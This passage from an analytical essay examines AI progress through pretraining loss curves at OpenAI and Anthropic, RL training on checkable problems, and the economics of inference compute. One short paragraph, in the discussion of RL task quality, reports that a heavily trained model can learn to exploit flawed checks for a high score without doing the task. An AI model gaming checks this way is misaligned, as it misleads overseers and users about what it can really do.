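Such an error would mostly work in the wrong direction to explain the break. Suppose that the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91, because the same total error would be spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would therefore reflect a real improvement of 0.054, and the flat stretch would look flatter than it was. To create the fall in 2026, OpenAI would have had to switch again, to a tokenizer that cut the same code into about 19% more tokens. That would reverse the move to larger vocabularies, and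 nothing suggests that it happened.

OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text, but a small sample is unlikely to produce a fall this large. Because every model was tested on the same text, an unusually hard passage raises all of their losses together. If the losses of two models on a single token typically differ by 0.5, the random error in the average difference is 0.5/√n for n independent tokens, or 0.005 for 10,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even if the sample were equivalent to only 100 independent tokens, the error would be 0.05, about a third of the fall.

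Ord's objection to testing on code is harder to dismiss. Ord argues that developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so such a test would exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against this from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov tested their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. The three measures rose and fell closely together, and the choice among them made little difference to Ivanov's main result, which concerns how quickly capability improves at a fixed loss.

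That is reassuring about code in general, but less so about OpenAI's chart. Each of Ivanov's mixes combined three datasets, whereas OpenAI used a single codebase, and single datasets did not always agree so closely. If OpenAI's own models wrote part of that code, later models trained on similar output would also predict it more easily. The fall is very probably real, but it may overstate how much better the models became at predicting other kinds of text.

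### Anthropic's loss curve

A second company's data provide a partial check. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since Claude 1. These are some of the values that 凤凰网 reports:

| Model | Date | Loss | Fall since Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 11% |
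| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 11% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 24% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 28% |

Anthropic also had a flat stretch, but it lasted for only three versions of Claude Sonnet. From Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From April to September 2026, the loss of its released models fell by about 0.031 a year, one and a half times as fast. Including the internal model from November raises that to 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. This higher figure overstates the speedup in 2026, because the chart plots the internal model before its release but most of the earlier models at their release dates.

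According to Techkoll, METR reads the curve similarly. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. So pretraining probably sped up at both companies, but only OpenAI had the long plateau.

The loss levels of the two curves cannot be compared, because the companies used different test text and tokenizers. If they could, Claude 1, from early 2023, would be a far better predictor of text than GPT-6.2 Astra. A fall of 0.02 is not comparable either, since it is over 6% of Claude 1's loss but only about 2% of GPT-4's.

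Percentage changes in loss are somewhat safer to compare, but still imperfect, because part of the loss on any text is unpredictable for any model, and that part varies with the text. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 6% a year. From Claude 1 to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's fell by nearly 8% a year. The two companies made fairly similar progress over the full period, but most of OpenAI's came at the beginning and the end.

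### Why OpenAI's loss fell when it did

That pattern fits an account in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to gw, OpenAI's attempts to scale up pretraining failed for about two years before succeeding with a model known inside the company as Spud. The model arrived in about March 2026, close to the trend break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

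OpenAI had also been adding computing power during those years, so once pretraining worked again, the company could quickly run larger versions. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs usually take three or four months, which leaves time for one more scale-up or a few overlapping ones. gw doesn't treat any of this as proved, but considers it the leading explanation.

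More computing could explain part of the fall even if there was no backlog of research. How much it could explain depends on the returns to computing, and the evidence about those returns is conflicting. If Karpathy's figure is right, using ten times GPT-4's computing for GPT-4.5 produced a fall of only 0.034. At that rate, getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take another 2,400 times as much computing, which nobody had.

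The scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 predicts much better returns. Its exponent is 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and the same improvement would take only about 17 times GPT-4.5's compute. If the largest runs grew 3.5- to 4.5-fold a year, as in estimates discussed by Redwood Research, they would have grown roughly 9- to 13-fold between the two releases. Compute could therefore account for most of the fall if returns were as good as the 2020 law predicts, but only a small part if they were closer to those seen with GPT-4.5.

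Anthropic's experience suggests that very large training runs were not essential. According to 凤凰网, the company says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, yet its models' loss kept falling. OpenAI has not published comparable figures, so its increase in computing is unknown.

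Algorithmic progress was clearly under way during the flat years, and much of it came from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold.

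Sutskever's argument leaves out that developers got better at collecting, extracting and filtering text from the internet. Even if the internet is a fixed stock, these improvements made it more useful for training, so pretraining could keep gaining from data without a new supply of human writing.

If the two improvements multiply, they amount to a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far less than the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for AI capability in general. Some of the difference may come from the size of the experiments, which used at most 10¹⁹ operations. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new model design saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times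 as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger.

A 1.1x efficiency gain is easy to overlook, so experiments as small as Patel and Han's could miss most of an innovation's benefit in a frontier model.

These rates suggest roughly what a two-year backlog could do. At 1.9-fold a year, two years of progress is equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much computing, which under the 2020 scaling law would lower a loss of 0.904 to about 0.85. At sixfold a year, it is equivalent to 36 times as much, which would lower the loss to about 0.76, almost exactly GPT-6.2 Astra's level. The sixfold rate overstates the effect because it includes gains from RL and other later training that do not affect pretraining loss. Still, a backlog could plausibly explain between a third and most of the fall, with extra computing explaining much of the rest.

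Research itself may also have sped up in 2026. In his post, Pachocki describes an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances and, according to overfeed.news, suggests that a similar one could come as soon as 2027. Working through a backlog of advances would at first look the same as faster research, but the gains would slow once the backlog ran out. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon start falling more slowly again, perhaps at a rate closer to Anthropic's. The internal model from November 2026 shows no sign of that yet, but less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell. Catching up is more likely to be the main cause, because Anthropic's progress accelerated only modestly and capability indices show no matching break.

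### A stall at OpenAI

The plateau from 2023 to 2025 was mostly a stall. The same test showed a large improvement soon afterwards, so a limit in the test cannot explain the plateau. Saturation of pretraining doesn't fit either, because OpenAI then reduced loss more through pretraining in under a year than it had in the previous three years. For most of the plateau, OpenAI released models with nearly the same loss as GPT-4o, which suggests that it had not yet used its new compute, data and training methods in a successful pretraining run.

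GPT-4.5 is the main evidence for low returns, and it shows that a much larger run produced little improvement with the data and methods OpenAI had in 2024. Press reports that year were therefore probably right that big runs had disappointed. But it was a mistake to conclude that pretraining itself was nearly finished, because Anthropic's pretraining loss fell by another 10% in the 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in the same week as GPT-4.5.

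By the end of 2026, OpenAI had a model with a loss of 0.732. An S-curve fitted to the company's losses a year earlier would have shown a convincing floor near 0.87.

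## Reinforcement learning on reasoning: large gains from the same base models

OpenAI's models kept improving while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A reasoning model learns, mainly through RL, to write out a long chain of working before it answers.

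### How a model learns from checked answers

This kind of RL starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding tasks with automated tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. At each step, the model receives 48 maths problems and makes 16 separate attempts at each, 768 in all. Each attempt consists of reasoning followed by a solution. The checker grades only the final answer, typically giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

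The training algorithm then compares the attempts at the same problem and gives each one a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the right attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. Then the model tries another batch of problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

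If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so it learns little from very hard problems until it has improved on easier ones. Problems that have become too easy also waste computing, so Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any that the model gets right at least 90% of the time.

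The model learns to write longer solutions without being told to. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get the whole solution right only 36% of the time. If it checks its work and corrects half of its errors, that rises to 60%. Attempts that happen to include checking, or a second approach after the first one fails, are therefore right more often, and training makes both behaviors more common.

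In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for R1-Zero, a model it made by applying RL alone to a pretrained model. During training, the average answer grew from a few hundred tokens to roughly ten thousand. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Some of the extra length can be an artefact of the algorithm. Many versions average the adjustment over all the tokens in an attempt, so doubling the length of a wrong answer halves the penalty on each token. Developers also have to stop some attempts from running indefinitely. In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues cut off the reasoning at 12,288 tokens by inserting a phrase that makes the model give its final answer.

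### From o1 to o3 and its rivals

OpenAI introduced the method to the public with o1, which it previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and OpenAI's o3 in April.

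The method used little compute at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so developers had plenty of room to scale up. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

### Higher scores at the same loss

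Kaplan's December 2026 post allows an unusually direct look at how much this later training added, because it pairs the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on a capability index. The index is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网 reports these values:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
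| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. With almost the same loss as GPT-4o, o3 scored 22 points above it. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in eight months while its loss stayed the same, and most of that came with version 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. ("Claude 3.6" is the common nickname for an updated Claude 3.5.)

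The figures are fairly consistent across sources. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same values, rounded in places. Epoch AI's own index gives o1 142.7, almost identical to Anthropic's figure, but gives o3 147.1, with the upper end of the 90% interval at 148.5. Using Epoch AI's score for o3 would reduce the gain over GPT-4o to about 20 points.

The two indices differ much more for recent models. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on AECI but 162 on the public index. Anthropic also tests its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration, which favours Claude in any comparison between the companies. Neither problem much affects comparisons among OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025.

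Only part of the 22-point gain comes from RL training alone. The reasoning models also use far more inference compute per question, and Toby Ord estimates that longer answers account for most of the initial gain. Developers also use other kinds of training after pretraining, such as having a model imitate worked solutions. Capability indices rely heavily on maths, science and coding tests, where answers are easy to check and RL works best, so the gain in areas such as literary translation may have been much smaller.

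Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress depended on pretraining. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links an acceleration in 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper one.

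### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In October 2025, Ord argued that RL had improved models with little added compute only because it started from such a small amount, and that such gains were nearly over. His numbers come from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3, which plot AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis. Multiplying o1's inference compute by 100 raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying its RL compute by 100 raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The o3 chart fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

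Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two outside estimates suggest that the same improvement would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the improvement would take about a million times as much RL compute.

That didn't matter while RL was a tiny part of total training compute. The table below sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total.

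| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

By Ord's rule, each row brings the same gain as the one before, about 15 percentage points on AIME in the middle of the range. The first gain raises the cost of training by 9%, while the last multiplies it by nine. Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. A chart from xAI, which had no numbers on it, suggested Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought the leading companies might manage one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

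Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information RL gives a model. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining, whereas a right-or-wrong check provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, RL supplies about 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining. With attempts of a million tokens, which long agent tasks may need, the ratio is 3 million. The check provides the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it provides 0.08 bits on average.

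Ord himself says this comparison may exaggerate the problem. Much of the information in web text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit of information. Breadth seems more likely to suffer, because a model learns about thousands of unrelated subjects from pretraining but only about the chosen tasks from RL.

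The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument. It combines three rough conversions, and one of the estimates behind the second comes from small networks playing the board game Hex. Index scores allow a more direct comparison. From o1 to o3, RL compute rose a little over tenfold, and scores rose by 6.5 points on AECI and 4.4 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in pretraining compute raised scores by about 10 points. By this measure, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute gives the same improvement as about 1.5 to 2.3 tenfold increases in RL compute, whereas Ord estimates three. The comparison is crude, since o3 must have benefited from better methods as well as more compute, but it suggests that RL scaled poorly, though less poorly than Ord estimates.

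Ord's point about cost doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Some readers replied that developers have enormous incentives to find a more efficient form of RL. Others objected that wanting a trend to continue is no reason to expect a breakthrough. The same disagreement divides the slowdown and succession arguments. Researchers can at least test whether better methods can change the returns to RL.

### Fitting S-curves to training runs

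Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or American universities, ran the largest public test, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on a public set of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of those problems and, every 100 training steps, measured how often the model solved them. Then they fitted this curve to the results:

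R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct attempts after training with an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. M is the amount of computing needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B at 2, the model has made 50% of its possible gain at M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M, which leaves only 6% to gain from longer training.

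For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Across three runs of the same training, the estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02 either way. However, the forecast covers only one doubling of compute, and Ord's argument concerns increases of a thousandfold or more.

The study's most important finding for the slowdown debate is that the performance ceiling can move. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with a much larger one raised the ceiling substantially, and the larger model overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers later work, ranks model size as the most powerful way to scale RL among those Khatri and colleagues tried. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 and using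 larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, though both slowed early progress.

Even numerical rounding affected how well the model could perform. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the basic method's ceiling, the level it can't exceed however long it trains, from 0.52 to 0.61.

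Other choices mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Generating new attempts while the model was still training on earlier ones saved a lot of idle time but led to nearly the same final performance. Changing how the algorithm scaled the advantages made little difference to speed or ceiling. The distinction between the two is not completely clear, because dropping easy problems raised the ceiling in one test but seemed to affect mainly efficiency once Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices.

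They also warn that a method that looks better in a short run can level off at lower performance. A developer who chose methods based on short runs could therefore reach a limit that a different method would have avoided.

These curves are much steeper than OpenAI's. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, B was about 2 for the best method, so going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain took only four times as much compute. Ord's 10,000-fold figure corresponds to a B of about 0.3. OpenAI tested on AIME problems, which are not drawn from the training set, and may have added new training problems as training went on. Khatri and colleagues kept the same model and trained it repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, so it is not surprising that their gains leveled off sooner.

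A company can keep replacing the model, the problems and the algorithm, each time starting a new S-curve with a higher ceiling. So RL may itself be a stack of S-curves, and the flattening of one run is weak evidence about how the next will perform.

It is also unclear how often real training runs get close to a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only with far more computing than most RL projects have available. Over the range it studied, a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an S-curve both fitted the data extremely well. For maths, both gave reliable forecasts up to twice the computing used for the fit, while forecasts for coding and planning varied more. The straight line must fail eventually, because no model can get more than 100% of its answers right, but the early data do not show when that will happen.

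### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, then the pretrained model sets the final ceiling. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, then its chance over k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first problem 80% of the time but never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, RL has raised the average score from 5.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the pretrained model averages 96% and the RL model only 50%. RL has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

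In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared how models performed on maths, coding and visual reasoning before and after RL. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. By contrast, models trained to imitate a stronger model gained abilities that their pretrained versions lacked.

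Lucky guesses complicate such tests. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues inspected answers to some of the hardest problems and found that most had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. But when Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only correct answers whose reasoning another model judged sound, models trained with RL stayed ahead of their base models even with many attempts.

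The main opposing experiment is ProRL (Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025). The team suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours and a mixture of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the original model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained one often succeeded. The range of problems the model could solve grew most in areas where the original had been weakest. In maths, where the original was already strong, that range sometimes shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

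A small model that has never seen a kind of puzzle may fail for trivial reasons, such as not understanding the required format, so success after RL doesn't prove that it learned to reason in new ways. More controlled experiments avoid that problem. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it to combine two of them. The model went on to combine more than two, which it had never practised. In other artificial tasks, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that RL extended a model's range only when the training problems were slightly beyond what it could already do.

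A calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a pretrained model gets each kind of step right 20% of the time. It completes the proof about once in ten million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but in practice nobody could have got that proof from the pretrained model. In a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts, the proof would look like a new ability.

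*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains the scaling of RL by how training selects among a model's strategies, which supports the idea that selection plays a large part. In a simple version with two strategies, the share s of attempts that use the better one grows at a rate proportional to s × (1 − s). This rule produces a logistic curve, so the model's performance would follow an S-curve with a ceiling at the better strategy's success rate. That ceiling could rise only if the model found an even better strategy, which is more likely with a stronger pretrained model or with practice on harder problems.

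The major mathematical results that AI models produced in 2026 do not settle the dispute, because those models had better pretraining as well as more RL. If RL depends on what the pretrained model can occasionally do, the recent fall in pretraining loss should also have made RL more productive.

### Did RL bring only a one-time gain?

A hypothesis that circulated on AI forums in 2025 follows from Ord's point about cost. On this view, progress sped up because RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute, and it would return to its earlier pace once the two were equal. By one estimate, the whole effect would move the time-horizon trend forward by less than a year.

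OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in about four months. If RL started at 1% of pretraining compute, two such increases would bring it level with pretraining. After that, RL could grow only as fast as the total training budget. If that budget grew 3.5- to 4.5-fold a year, the range Redwood Research discussed, a tenfold increase would take 18 to 22 months, so RL compute would add to capability about a fifth as fast as before.

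Later models with nearly unchanged pretraining kept improving quickly, according to Anthropic's 2026 figures as reported by 凤凰网, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they should improve much more slowly than o1 and o3 did. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August, loss fell by less than 1%, from 0.250 to 0.248, but AECI rose by 4.7 points. That is over 2 points a month, about the same rate as from GPT-4o to o3 and faster than from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. Fable 5.2, from September, scored 3.6 points higher than an internal model from August with almost the same loss (0.237 versus 0.238).

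These are short periods, and a few points on the index can be noise. Anthropic has not published how much RL compute it used, so it may still have been catching up. It may also have improved its training tasks or let the models reason for longer. Even if the catch-up hypothesis is correct about compute, progress may not slow, because Khatri and colleagues found that better methods can raise the performance ceiling without more compute.

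Kaplan seems to expect that RL can still improve models a lot. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, and Kaplan objected that developers would respond by applying very heavy RL to smaller and cheaper pretrained models. That strategy would make little sense if RL had few gains left to offer.

Task quality may become a tighter limit than compute. Kaplan says Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each with its own tasks and checks. If a check has a flaw, a model under heavy training can learn to exploit it for a high score instead of doing the task. More RL compute then makes the model better at cheating, and the only remedy is a better check.

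## Inference compute and agents: paying for more work on each task

RL teaches a model to use long reasoning well, but that reasoning costs money every time the model answers. Spending on it has grown a great deal since late 2024.

### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use more compute on a task is to let one model reason for longer before it answers. The surrounding software does little more than set an effort level or a token limit.

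A model can also attempt the same question many times and have software select one answer. The selection step often limits the gain. If a coding problem comes with automated tests, one success in 1,000 attempts is enough, because software can run every program and keep the one that passes. Without such a check, the usual method is to take the most common answer. That works well if the model is right 40% of the time and rarely repeats a mistake. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the software more likely to select the wrong answer.

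An agent uses inference compute in a loop of actions and results. The harness carries out the actions, so it can supply information the model could not produce by thinking, such as an error message from a real computer. It also manages the agent's memory, since a long job can generate more text than the model can read at once.

In a team of agents, a coordinator (a program or another model) divides up the work, passes messages and combines the results. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) counts a system as a team only if at least one model call can read the output of another line of work, so five independent attempts followed by a vote are not a team. This distinction explains much of the apparent benefit of teams.

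### Reading a chart with a logarithmic cost axis

Companies usually present the returns to inference compute on a chart with the score on the vertical axis and computing or cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calls these log-x charts. Equal distances along the horizontal axis represent equal multiples, so a straight line means

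score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

C is the cost per task, a is the score when C is 1, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in cost adds. Raising the score by g points multiplies the cost by 10^(g/b), whatever the starting score. Steeply diminishing returns therefore appear as a straight line on such a chart.

In the best-known example, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 in December 2024 on 100 visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs, one with 6 samples per puzzle and one with 1,024, which used 172 times as much compute. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the next version of the benchmark, reports that the first run scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and the second scored 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

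Spending 100 times as much therefore raised the score by 12 points, or 6 points for each tenfold increase. The cost of running the whole set rose from $20,000 to $2 million, and the model solved 12 more puzzles, so each extra one cost about $165,000. Ord notes that an untrained person could solve such a puzzle for about $3.

If the straight line continued, a score of 94% would cost $200,000 per puzzle and 100% would cost $2 million. The line has to flatten eventually, since scores can't exceed 100%. If each hundredfold increase in cost instead halved the error, as this one did, $2 million per puzzle would bring the score only to 94%. Two data points are too few to tell which pattern would hold.

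The prices are also rough estimates, because OpenAI had not yet put o3 on sale. ARC Prize listed the cheaper run at $2,680, or about $27 per puzzle, well below the later figure of $200. The compute ratio is more reliable, and it gives a similar slope of about 5.4 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The Forethought essay warns against two common misreadings. A straight line doesn't show that a method is clever, because researchers got similar lines by running a model thousands of times and keeping its best answers. Comparing models at different costs is also misleading. On these puzzles, o1's best score was 32% and o3 reached 88% a few months later, but the expensive o3 run used over 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. A fair comparison would test both models across the same range of costs. Ord would be most impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau.

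### Ord's split of the gain

In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used charts of this kind to divide the gain from reasoning models into two parts. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "Claude 3.6", which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from, and plotted scores against the number of tokens in the answers. The results for Claude 3.7 at different thinking budgets form a roughly straight line, and the older model's result lies a little below that line.

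The vertical gap at the older model's answer length is the gain from RL without extra inference compute. Ord attributes the rest of the improvement, which comes as answers get longer, to inference.

| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
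| Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long, so each tenfold increase in tokens added around 19 points. Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that inference accounted for about half of the gain, by comparing the old model with the new one with thinking switched off. Ord points out that even then, the new model's answers were about twice as long, so some of the apparent gain from training came from longer answers.

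One objection is that Anthropic may have altered the pretrained model or other parts of the training between the two versions, and nobody outside the company can separate the effects of those changes from the effect of RL. Ord replies that an improved starting model would leave even less of the gain for RL to explain. That reply is fair, but the data still come from one pair of models at one company.

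The split also depends on the answer length at which the models are compared. The older model had not learned to use answers 30 times as long. If longer answers would not have raised its MATH score, a comparison at the longest length would credit RL with all 34 points. Since most of the improvement required RL, the 82% is better understood as the share that users must pay for each time they use the model.

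Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They can let a model use a lot of compute on hard problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them in fewer steps, which gives it much of the benefit without the long answers. If this works well, a high inference share in one generation partly previews what the next will do with less compute. Ord could not test this with a single generation, and he says the most important further work is to compare generations of reasoning models.

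### A cost that recurs with every use

A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over every later use, but it pays for extra inference on every answer. Suppose it could get the same improvement by spending another $100 million on training or by raising the cost of each answer from 1 cent to 10 cents. At 10 billion answers a year, the extra inference would cost $900 million, so training would be much cheaper. At 100 million answers a year, the extra inference would cost only $9 million.

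Extra inference compute suits rare, valuable problems. A research group might pay thousands of dollars for a proof, but hardly anyone would pay 10 cents for a better recipe. Users can also save the extra compute for hard questions, and they benefit immediately instead of waiting months for a training run.

The economic limit on inference spending per task is roughly the price of having a person do the work. If a model costs 1% as much as a person, spending on it can rise 100-fold before the person becomes cheaper. Further gains then have to come from lower prices or a better model.

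But spending more per task does not always bring a model closer to that limit, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, an AI that costs $3 for a one-hour task and $24 for an eight-hour task is 2.5% as expensive as the engineer on both. If the AI instead costs $60 for the one-hour task, it is 50% as expensive, and one more doubling would eliminate its cost advantage. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at about the same relative cost, though it thinks that winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did rely on spending more per unit of work.

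Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) was more pessimistic. He used a METR chart of the task length that agents could manage at different budgets, and divided cost by length to get an hourly rate. Each model's rate was lowest at a particular task length. For o3, the rate rose from $40 an hour at that length to $350 an hour for the longest tasks it could manage, about 1.5 hours. Grok 4's rate rose from $0.40 to $13. Models that managed longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considered moderate evidence of an exponential rise.

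Ord acknowledges that his figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and more expensive model. His method also inflates the rate because it starts from the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon, which has to cover some successes on tasks much longer than that horizon. In METR's run data, GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

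In the same data, recent models completed tasks near the limit of their abilities for around 3% of what a human would have cost, and this share had not risen. The figure covers only successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper, but there is no upward trend when failures are included either. For software tasks, then, Redwood Research's explanation fits better than Ord's.

### Rising bills and falling prices

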